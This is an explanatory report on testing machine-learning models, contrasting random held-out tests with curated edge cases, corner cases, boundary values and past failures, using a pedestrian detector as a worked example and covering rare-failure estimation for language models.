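# Testing machine-learning models with edge cases, combinations of extreme values and past failures

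## What a random held-out test measures

Machine-learning models learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Before people rely on a model, they run it on cases whose right answers they already know and count the mistakes. Most testers take those cases at random from the same pool of data as the training examples. Some also add cases chosen on purpose, such as inputs at the limits of what the model should handle, inputs that combine several extreme conditions, or inputs that this model or another has already got wrong. The reason for adding chosen cases depends on what random ones fail to measure, so this report covers the random test first.

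Here, a *model* takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns an output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A *label* is the correct output for a given input, often assigned by a person. Developers fit the model to a *training set*, a collection of inputs with their labels. A *test set* is another such collection, used only to check the model's outputs. A *random held-out test* uses cases drawn at random from the same source as the training data and kept out of training. A *curated set* holds cases chosen because a tester knows or suspects that the model fails on them.

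### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants to test a model that detects pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. The model's *operating conditions*, the situations it is meant to work in, are ordinary streets by day and night. The tester tracks four *factors*, which are conditions that vary from case to case, and divides each into three *levels*.

| Factor | Low extreme (5% of cases) | Ordinary (90%) | High extreme (5%) |
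|---|---|---|---|
| Light | near darkness | daylight or good street lighting | glare from a low sun |
| Distance | very close | middle distances | very far |
| Walking speed | standing still | walking | running |
| Pedestrian height | small child | most people | very tall adult |

Each test case is an image with one pedestrian, and the detector fails if it misses that person. (A real test would also count false alarms.) To keep the arithmetic simple, the four factors are assumed to be independent, so their shares can be multiplied. In reality, small children are probably rarer outdoors after dark. All four factors are ordinary in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the images. A small child in near darkness appears in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or one in 400.

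### Why testers draw the cases at random

Say the detector runs on 10,000 random test images and misses the pedestrian in 100. The tester reports a failure rate of 1%. In symbols, for a model $f$ and $n$ test cases with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the measured rate is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. What the carmaker wants to know is $R(f)$, the expected failure rate on the images that the detector will meet in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify treating the first number as an estimate of the expected rate. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, a requirement that the field abbreviates to "i.i.d.", for independent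 and identically distributed. And there must be enough of them. For the carmaker's purpose, that single distribution also has to match the streets where the cars will drive.

Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased. If a tester repeated the test with many fresh samples, some scores would be too high and some too low, but their average would approach the true rate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. At a true rate of 1%, it is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.1 with 10,000. It doesn't depend on the number of possible street scenes. The tester also needs no theory of how the model works or where it might go wrong.

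*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be the first split into training and test data to Bledsoe, who used 1,800 handwritten characters that Bell Labs had collected from 50 writers around 1959. He used 40 writers for training and 10 for testing, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. The practice became a norm only in the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had for years funded work on machine translation and vision that never delivered what was promised. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how it turned to shared datasets and scores on unseen data to check for progress, and a researcher quoted by Hardt and Recht called the resulting speech programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof".

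A random held-out test predicts how a model will perform in use only if the data it meets there resembles the sample. Developers have sometimes made the test data resemble the training data themselves. Hardt and Recht describe how this happened with MNIST, for two decades the standard set of handwritten digits. In the original government data, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups before re-splitting them. This gave them a random held-out test, but they lost a test of whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting can read the students'.

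Drawing the training and test data from the same source also hides certain faults. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that any correlation in the training data turns up again in an i.i.d. test set, which is why the score is a fair estimate of performance on more data of that kind. A model that relies on an accidental correlation is therefore not penalized in the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink is a good clue in a random held-out test, but a patient whom no doctor has examined yet has no ink.

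A model may score lower on new data even when the data is collected to match the original source closely. Hardt and Recht report that when researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks by following the original procedures, every model they tried scored substantially lower on the new images. The models ranked in largely the same order, so the old scores were still useful for choosing between them, but those scores overestimated accuracy on new data.

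### How often, and where

"How often does the detector fail?" and "does it fail on small children in near darkness?" are separate questions, and the overall score answers only the first. To see this, divide the inputs into *strata*, groups that each have their own share of real use and their own failure rate. If stratum $s$ has share $w_s$ and failure rate $r_s$, then

$$R = \sum_s w_s r_s$$

and many different sets of $r_s$ give the same total.

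Suppose two detectors are tested on the 10,000 test images, about 25 of which show a small child in near darkness. Detector A misses 1% of pedestrians in every stratum, or about 100 in total. Detector B misses all 25 children in the dark and 75 other pedestrians, so both detectors score 99%. On a route past a school in winter, where such children might make up 4% of the cases, A would still fail 1% of the time, but B would fail about 4.7% of the time.

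The tester could have caught B by breaking the results down by light and height together. That requires a record of both factors for every image, and somebody has to think of checking the pair. The test set also needs enough dark-and-small cases. A set of 400 images would contain one on average, and might well contain none.

D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models did about equally well on random held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. So even with suitable training data, a developer can't tell from a good held-out score which of several quite different models training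 produced. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accordingly treat finding out where a model does well or poorly as a goal of evaluation in its own right.

The score above also hides severity, because it counts every miss as 1. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives almost the same example, in which the usual metrics treat failing to recognise a pedestrian on the sidewalk the same as failing to recognise one crossing the road. A tester could instead assign a severity $c_s$ to a failure in each stratum and report $\sum_s w_s r_s c_s$. Somebody then has to decide how many missed pedestrians on the sidewalk equal one missed in the road, and Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that such harms always fit on a single scale. Leaving severity out doesn't avoid this decision, because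 it treats all failures as equally severe.

The average is still useful. A carmaker needs it to estimate how many pedestrians a detector will miss per million, or to tell which of two detectors misses fewer, and can't get it from a collection of hard cases.

### What researchers have reported

Hutchinson and colleagues also examined how researchers tested models in practice. They sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, and found evaluations of models in 195. Of these, 175 used test data distributed like the training data, including 97 of the 98 vision papers and 78 of the 97 language papers. Differently distributed data was used in 53 papers, at least 33 of which used both kinds, and the 142 papers without it reported results only on data distributed like the training data.

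The 53 papers shouldn't be counted as searches for hard cases. Some of the language papers, for example, trained on text about one subject, such as earthquakes, and tested on text about another, such as floods. A tester can change the source of the data in this way without any idea of where the model is weak. Most papers also didn't take full advantage of the statistics that justify a random test, since only 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation.

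These figures are old, and the closest later count measures something slightly different. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, meaning standard test sets, for large language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. In 55.2%, the makers targeted at least some of the items, which means that they defined a space of tasks and picked items from it strategically. Picking items to cover a topic is different from picking them because a model fails on them, so these results don't show a wholesale move to curated sets. But many language-model scores have probably lost the guarantee that random sampling gave, because a score on hand-picked items doesn't estimate an average over anything in particular unless the makers say what the items represent. Of the papers reviewed, 16.0% used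 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Averages and stress conditions

*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) criticizes machine-learning testing by contrasting it with ordinary software testing. Software testers think about how code might break and write test cases for those conditions, however rare they are. Machine-learning testers average results, giving equal weight to all data points, all contexts and all types of error. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%, as detector B does.

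Language researchers once tested systems on both random samples and constructed examples. In a 1986 paper, Guida and Mauri proposed using a random sample to check how well a system handled concepts, and a constructed set that expressed the same meaning in different wordings. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, who cite that paper, suspect that researchers stopped testing this broadly because statistical methods were so successful in the 1990s.

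The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, and its comparison with software is loose. A software tester can isolate a small piece of code and usually knows what it should do. A trained detector has no separate piece for "children at night", and no written rule whose limits a tester could look up. The main point doesn't depend on the analogy, though, because it follows from the arithmetic of weighted averages. A stratum with a share of 0.25% can never change the overall failure rate by more than 0.25 percentage points, even if the model fails on every case in it.

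### Adding to the test set or to the training set

A carmaker that learns about detector B's problem might collect 1,000 more images of small children in near darkness. Developers could add them to the training set and retrain, which might improve the detector, or testers could add them to the test set to measure more precisely how badly the unchanged detector performs. The same images can't be used for both, because once a model has trained on an image, a correct output may mean only that it memorised that image. Testers would need new images of children in the dark to find out whether the model learned anything general.

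Developers can also gradually undo the separation between training and test data by repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its results on one test set. In a 1973 textbook quoted by Hardt and Recht, Duda and Hart warned of this kind of "training on the testing data". The score drifts away from the true failure rate even though no test image enters the training set.

Testers also have to keep the new images separate from the random test set. If they added all 1,000 to the original 10,000, detector B would fail on about 1,100 of 11,000 images, or 10%. That is neither its failure rate in use (1%) nor its failure rate on small children in the dark (100%).

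## Why random samples miss rare failures

A random sample may include none of the rare cases that a model gets wrong, or so few that the failures don't noticeably change the overall result. A tester can use simple arithmetic to estimate both risks and to decide when it would be better to choose cases deliberately.

### The chance of drawing none

Suppose that a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of real use. A random draw is of some other kind with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws contain none of this kind with probability

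$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. The product $np$ is the average number of such cases in a sample. If it is 1, the sample contains none about 37% of the time. A tester with 400 images who wants to see a small child in near darkness is in that position. Even at an average of 3, one sample in 20 has none.

Each of the detector's four factors has two extremes, which makes 24 possible pairs of extremes, 32 triples and 16 quadruples. In the table below, a combination counts as present regardless of the levels of the other factors.

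| Extremes together | Combinations | Share of use, each | Average number in 10,000 images | Chance that a given one is absent | Combinations absent on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 24 | 0.25% | 25 | negligible | 0 |
| Three | 32 | 0.0125% | 1.25 | 29% | about 9 |
| Four | 16 | 0.000625% | 0.0625 | 94% | about 15 |

A random sample of 10,000 images covers every pair but misses about nine of the triples and nearly all of the quadruples. The tester needs about 24,000 images for a 95% chance of including a particular triple, such as a small child running in near darkness, and about 480,000 for a particular quadruple. Including all 16 quadruples takes even more.

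A test can also include a rare combination without the model failing on it. If the detector misses 30% of the small children who run in near darkness, the probability that a random image produces such a failure is 0.000125 × 0.3, or about 1 in 27,000. A test of 10,000 random images then has a 69% chance of containing no such failure.

### What a test without failures rules out

Now suppose that a detector passes every case. If its true failure rate were $p$, it would get through $n$ random cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

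$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: about $3/p$ failure-free cases bound the failure rate at $p$ with 95% confidence. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, give the exact bound for other levels of confidence, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95%. After 1,000 random images without a miss, the carmaker can claim a failure rate below 0.3%, and no better.

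The 95% means that a detector with a failure rate of $p$ or more would get through that many cases without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this detector's failure rate is below $p$. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

A random test must be very large to show that failures are very rare. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million failure-free tests. Developers of language models often have far fewer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did no misgrading in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still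 be as high as about 1 in 930.

The bound is much weaker for a single stratum. If the detector finds all 25 small children in near darkness, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 11% for such children. If it passes the only image of some triple, the tester can rule out only a rate above 95%. To get the bound for dark-and-small cases down to 1%, the tester needs about 300 of them without a failure, which would take a random sample of 120,000 images. The same bound for a triple would take 2.4 million.

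Finding one failure takes far fewer random cases than measuring how often it occurs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes this point about the chance that a model reproduces a training text. If a failure has probability $p$, about $3/p$ random cases will probably include at least one. To estimate $p$ to within about 10%, a tester needs roughly 100 failures, which takes about $100/p$ cases.

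### How the overall score dilutes a large change

Random samples also make it hard to tell when a new version is worse. The next table groups the detector's images by how many of the four factors are at an extreme. The shares follow from the running example. The failure rates are invented, on the assumption that failures become more likely as hard conditions combine.

| Factors at an extreme | Share of use | Cases in 10,000 | Failure rate | Expected failures |
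|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 6,561 | 0.5% | 32.8 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 2,916 | 1% | 29.2 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 486 | 5% | 24.3 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 36 | 30% | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 0.98% | 97.7 |

Suppose a retrained detector misses 60% of pedestrians in the three-extreme cases, up from 30%. The expected number of failures in 10,000 random images rises from about 98 to about 108. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, so the old detector would produce 108 or more failures in roughly one sample out of six. The tester would need about 70,000 images for each version for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

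With 200 images that each combine three extreme values, expected failures rise from 60 to 120. The standard deviation of each count is about 7, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. A random sample would need about 55,600 images to contain 200 of this kind.

The tester could instead run both versions on the same 10,000 images and compare the results image by image, which removes chance differences between separate samples. But only about 36 of the images combine three extreme values, and retraining usually fixes some errors and introduces others among the rest, which can hide a change in those 36.

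To find out how many more pedestrians the new version will miss on the road, the tester has to weight this result by the 0.36% share.

### When chosen cases find more failures

The examples so far make choosing look obviously better, but they assume a good deal. Written out, the argument is:

1. The tester wants to find failures, and doesn't need this set of cases to estimate the overall failure rate.
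2. The model fails more often in some parts of the input space than in others.
3. The tester knows, or can guess better than chance, which parts those are.
4. A chosen case doesn't cost so much more than a random one that the tester could have bought more failures by running extra random cases.
5. So the tester finds more failures on the same budget by taking cases from those parts.

A random case fails with the overall probability $R$, which is the weighted average of the stratum rates, and a case from stratum $s$ fails with probability $r_s$. Moving a case from the random sample into stratum $s$ therefore raises the expected number of failures only if $r_s$ is greater than $R$. With the rates in the table, 200 random images contain about two failures and 200 three-extreme images contain 60. A set of 200 all-ordinary images contains one, so a tester who deliberately chooses them finds fewer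 failures than random sampling would.

*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much analysis systematic testing can require before it becomes less efficient than random testing. A case that combines three extreme values is about 30 times as likely to make the detector fail as a random image, so it can cost up to 30 times as much before random images find more failures for the same money. Staging a child's run across a dark road might well cost more than 30 times as much as taking a frame from an ordinary drive, although labelling the random frame adds to its cost too.

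Testers have argued most about whether they know where failures are denser. Software researchers debated this when discussing *partition testing*, in which the tester divides a program's inputs into classes and runs at least one test from each. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two books of the late 1970s. In one, Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" method of designing tests. In the other, Thayer and his co-authors recommended it for the final testing of a program.

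Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulation to compare random testing with partition testing, which divides inputs into classes and tests each class. They concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. According to Hamlet and Taylor, the simulated programs had 25 or 50 input classes. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The partition tester ran one test per class, and the random tester ran the same number of tests on inputs drawn from any class. The partition tester was only slightly more likely to find a failure, and 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests.

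Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation, varying the number of bad classes, how bad these were, and how many tests each class received. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective. When they made the bad classes rarer in use, so that random tests would reach them less often, the figure fell only to 77%.

This is because the simulated partition testing used no information about which classes contained failures. Running one test in each class avoids testing some classes twice and others not at all, but this helps only a little because it doesn't direct more tests to the classes where the program fails.

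Hamlet and Taylor then simulated "hidden" classes, which random inputs rarely reach. The results depended entirely on the failure rate within those classes. When a tenth of the hidden inputs failed, partition testing found a failure 88% of the time. When only one in 100,000 failed, it did no better than random testing, and below that it did worse, because its tests of hidden inputs were wasted. They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more heavily where failures are likely. Whether the inputs in a class all behave alike matters much less, though earlier researchers had thought it decisive.

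Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used formal analysis instead of simulations. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, a good partition groups the failing inputs so that they make up a large share of at least one class. If the partition instead spreads them thinly over large classes, and the tester takes few tests from those classes, partition testing can be many times weaker than random testing.

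For example, suppose the detector's only weakness is umbrellas, which the tester doesn't track, and it misses pedestrians only in otherwise ordinary images. It misses 1.5% of the people in the all-ordinary group and none in the other groups, so its overall failure rate is again about 0.98%. The tester spreads 200 images evenly over the five groups in the table, 40 to each. Only 40 of these images can contain a failure, compared with about 131 in a random sample of 200. The tester therefore has a 45% chance of finding at least one failure, but would have had an 86% chance with the random sample.

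A tester can rule out this kind of loss by giving each stratum the same share of the tests as it has of the inputs. Chen and Yu proved that this *proportional sampling* is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. In the notation used above, with $n_s = n w_s$ cases in stratum $s$, the chance of finding no failure is

$$\prod_s (1-r_s)^{n w_s} \le \Big(1-\sum_s w_s r_s\Big)^n$$

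because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean. They later proved the converse too. Any other allocation does worse than random testing for some arrangement of the failures.

This guarantee doesn't help much with rare failures. In a test of 10,000 images, proportional sampling includes exactly 36 three-extreme cases, the same number that a random sample includes on average. The expected number of failures is also the same. Chen and colleagues report that a refined version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average in programs with planted errors. They recommend proportional sampling to testers who have no information about where the failures are, and accept that other allocations may be better for testers who have some.

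If failures probably lie close together but nobody knows where, a tester can also spread the random cases out. Chen and colleagues describe a method that draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. On 9 of 12 published programs, it reached the first failure with far fewer tests than ordinary random sampling, in the best case half as many. For images, though, the tester would first need a distance measure that places scenes close together when they are hard for the same reason.

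*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) claims that some of the early conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Ntafos (2001) notes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that the early studies counted a method as successful if it found at least one failure. This measure suits a program that should have no faults, but it suits a machine-learning model badly. Hamlet and Taylor objected that the simulated programs failed about 4% of the time, far too often for released software, but plenty of machine-learning models fail that often. The detector fails on about 98 of 10,000 random images, so its tester already knows that it misses people and wants to know which ones.

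So the debate doesn't refute the case for choosing test inputs, but it makes that case depend almost entirely on the tester's evidence about where the model is weak. Dividing the inputs into neat classes doesn't provide that evidence. Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that somebody has reason to distrust, such as a routine that has failed before or one that its own programmer feels uneasy about. A carmaker might have similar reasons to distrust its detector in near darkness if the training set contained few dark images or an earlier version failed there. But nobody suspected the umbrellas, and only the random sample had a good chance of finding them.

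### Miles of driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to provide clear statistical evidence that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. The distance is greater if some deaths occur or if the aim is to show a modest improvement on human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that hundreds of millions of miles would be needed, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the fleets of 2016 tens and sometimes hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

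A tester can shorten the distance by counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from the same study's graph that about a million miles would be enough for crashes, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and air bags will still prevent deaths in driverless cars. That is reasonable, but a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely scrapes a bumper but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at speed could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

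The calculation also uses no information about the car except its mileage. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025. The researcher argued that developers take many precautions before a car drives, so the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Even with this approach, the researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the confidence before the driving started. Testing chosen cases is one way to build that earlier confidence.

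### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT has reportedly received over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour happens thousands of times a day.

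Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare behaviours from a small random sample of prompts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on most attempts and harmful instructions on a few. They measured the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording a pass or a failure. These probabilities can differ widely across a thousand prompts with no observed failures, and the highest ones show how close the model is to failing.

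They then extrapolated from the highest values. Each probability $p$ becomes a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, far enough out, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts with a score above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of $n$ future prompts, they extended the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds.

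They tested this on prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more, mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

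The method therefore extrapolates from a random sample to one 100 to 1,000 times larger, which was the largest range Jones and colleagues could check. The extrapolation works only if future prompts come from the same source as the sample and the trend among the ten worst prompts continues. If a model fails on one peculiar kind of prompt that the sample doesn't contain, the fitted line won't account for that failure. The researchers didn't study changes in the kind of prompt between testing and use, and they note that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. They also caution that searching for failures directly can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

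Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to make rare failures more frequent during the test and then correct for the increase. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand attempts typically contained no failures, which is too few to estimate the failure rate. Their method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and continues past the original model until failures are common. It then uses those failures to estimate how fast the rate falls on the way back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method can estimate probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000, whereas measuring them directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

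Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through its answers, copy the unfinished answers that look likely to end badly, and drop some of the others. Each answer has a weight for the probability it represents, so the estimate is right on average even if the guesses about which answers will end badly are poor. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) aim to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but they tested their method only on very small models. They found that some competing methods end up estimating exactly zero, and that the best method depends on whether the developer would rather overestimate or underestimate a danger.

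All three methods need a definition of the failure before they start, such as a rule that flags insecure code, a score for toxic text or a particular word. Developers can use them to estimate how rare a failure is with a small fraction of the computation that random sampling needs, but only for failures that someone already suspects.

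## Edge cases, corner cases and boundary values

A tester who doesn't yet know where a model is weak can start with the limits of its inputs, because training examples are scarce there and the right output often changes there.

### What the terms mean

An *edge case* has one factor at or near its limit, such as an otherwise ordinary pedestrian in near darkness. A *corner case* has several factors at or near their limits at once, such as a small child running in near darkness. A *boundary value* lies at, just inside or just outside a limit where the correct behaviour, or the model's behaviour, changes. If the carmaker requires detection up to 80 metres, then 79, 80 and 81 metres are boundary values.

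An *outlier* is a case far from the rest of the data. Whether a case is an outlier depends on the dataset. A man 2.10 metres tall is an outlier in a sample of the general population but not in a sample of professional basketball players. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong answer. The alteration is usually so small that the right answer stays the same.

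Other authors use "corner case" more loosely, without indicating how many factors are extreme. Herbold and Haar (2020), in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, apply it to almost any awkward data, including datasets that repeat the same value. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, use it for patients so obviously ill that a simple rule could identify them.

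Some inputs are hard to place in these categories even when the definitions are fixed. One example is a photograph of a wolf on a beach. Wolves and beaches are both common in photographs but rarely appear together, and a model that has learned to recognise wolves partly by the snow around them may fail. The photograph is a rare combination of ordinary values, with neither the animal nor the background at a limit. A tester who tries only extremes will therefore never produce it, but a covering array would include it because it systematically lists pairs of levels.

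A heart rate of 190 beats per minute is an edge case, because real patients have it and a model has to respond to it. A rate of 900 is impossible, so a model should reject it rather than calculate a meaningless risk of death.

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and someone with an average income and average debts scores 0.501. Nothing about this applicant is rare or extreme, but a slightly lower income would reverse the decision. The input is a boundary value because it is close to the point where the model's decision changes.

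These examples involve different kinds of limit, which the next table sets out for the pedestrian detector.

| Limit | What determines it | Example | Right behaviour beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted input range | The input format | Pixel brightness from 0 to 255 | Reject the image |
| Operating conditions | The carmaker's specification | Pedestrians up to 80 metres away | Whatever the carmaker specifies, possibly nothing |
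| Point where the output flips | Training | The distance at which the detector stops reporting a pedestrian | Depends on whether a pedestrian is there |

The last two limits can differ. A detector that starts missing pedestrians at 60 metres fails within its operating conditions, while one that starts missing them at 100 metres has some margin.

### Testing at known limits

A tester who knows a limit in advance can use *boundary value analysis*, a standard software testing technique, to choose cases around it. It applies to the detector and the pedestrian's distance as follows.

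1. Divide the range into classes of values that the model should treat alike. If the carmaker requires detection between 2 and 80 metres, the classes are below 2 metres, from 2 to 80, and above 80.
2. Find the limits between the classes, here 2 and 80 metres.
3. Choose the smallest step that matters, say 1 metre. Test at each limit, one step inside it and one step outside it, which gives 1, 2, 3, 79, 80 and 81 metres.
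4. Keep the other factors at ordinary levels, so that a failure points to distance. Add one case in which everything is ordinary, for comparison.

With $k$ factors that each have two limits, this takes at most $6k + 1$ cases, or 25 for the detector's four factors. One of those 25 is impossible because walking speed cannot be below zero.

Testing at boundary values works well on conventional software because programmers make mistakes at exact limits. For example, writing "greater than 80" instead of "at least 80" creates a fault that appears only at 80. A trained detector has no such line of code and probably gets worse gradually as pedestrians become smaller in the image. Its results at 79 and 81 metres will therefore hardly differ, and testers learn little from a single image at 80 metres. They should instead take many images near the limit, say from 75 to 80 metres, and measure the failure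 rate in that band.

The ordinary code that a model depends on does have sharp limits. Herbold and Haar tested the libraries that developers use to train models, and many of their tests checked how the libraries handle extreme numbers. The largest value that a standard 64-bit floating-point number can hold is about 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸. Calculations with numbers close to that can overflow, and calculations with extremely small numbers can round to zero.

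They designed 21 artificial datasets for classification algorithms, which learn to sort inputs into labelled classes, and 15 for clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. A few held unproblematic data. In others, the features ranged up to 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, every value was zero, all labels but one were the same, or one row contained 10¹⁰ while every other value was below 0.00001. Each test trained a model, used it to make predictions where that applied, and checked whether the program crashed. Developers call this a *smoke test*, and it doesn't require anyone to know the right predictions.

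Herbold and Haar pushed whole datasets to extremes, rather than one feature at a time as in textbook boundary value analysis. They did this because features, labels and the division into training and test data interact, and because it is unclear exactly where the valid inputs end. They also had to vary the algorithms' settings. One decision-tree program had 2,304 combinations of settings even with only two or three values for each, so running all 21 tests on every combination would have taken 48,384 runs. They instead used a scheme in which the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of settings.

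The tests covered 53 classification and 19 clustering algorithms in three established libraries, Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib, and revealed eleven previously unknown bugs. Every library had at least one bug, and two had severe ones. Extremely large values exposed most of the eleven. Two bugs made the program consume memory without limit, which can crash other programs on the same machine. Some bugs appeared only with particular settings.

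These were faults in training software, so they don't show whether a trained detector recognises children at night. Values near 10³⁰⁸ are also unlikely in real data unless a file is corrupted or another program has failed. But the tests take little effort to run, anyone can reuse them, and they found faults that the developers of mature libraries had missed.

### Searching for the point where the output flips

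Nobody writes down the point at which a trained model changes its answer, so the tester has to search for it. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, do this by using the result of each test to choose the next one. They look for pairs of inputs $a$ and $b$ such that

$$P(a) \neq P(b) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert a, b \rVert \le \delta$$

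where $P$ is the model's output, $\lVert a, b \rVert$ is the distance between the inputs and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The output changes somewhere between the two inputs of each pair, so a collection of such pairs traces the border between the model's classes.

Zhu and Bayley call an operation that turns existing test cases into new ones a *datamorphism*. A simple example is taking the midpoint of two cases. Suppose a detector in a simulator finds a walking adult at 40 metres and misses her at 120. The tester tries 80 metres. If the detector misses her there too, its output must change between 40 and 80, so the next test is at 60. Each test halves the gap, and ten tests narrow the original 80 metres to about 8 centimetres. The search locates only one change, but a model's output may change several times, so the tester has to repeat the search from many starting pairs.

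They built three search strategies into a testing tool called Morphy and proved that the strategies find borders. They evaluated them on 10 hand-written classifiers and on 48 models trained with eight learning algorithms on three real datasets, and judged them efficient for both.

A pair of inputs on the border isn't necessarily a failure, since every classifier has to change its output somewhere. If the detector stops detecting the adult at 63 metres, the tester can call that a failure because the carmaker requires detection at up to 80 metres. Someone who understands lending has to judge whether the lending model's border is in a sensible place.

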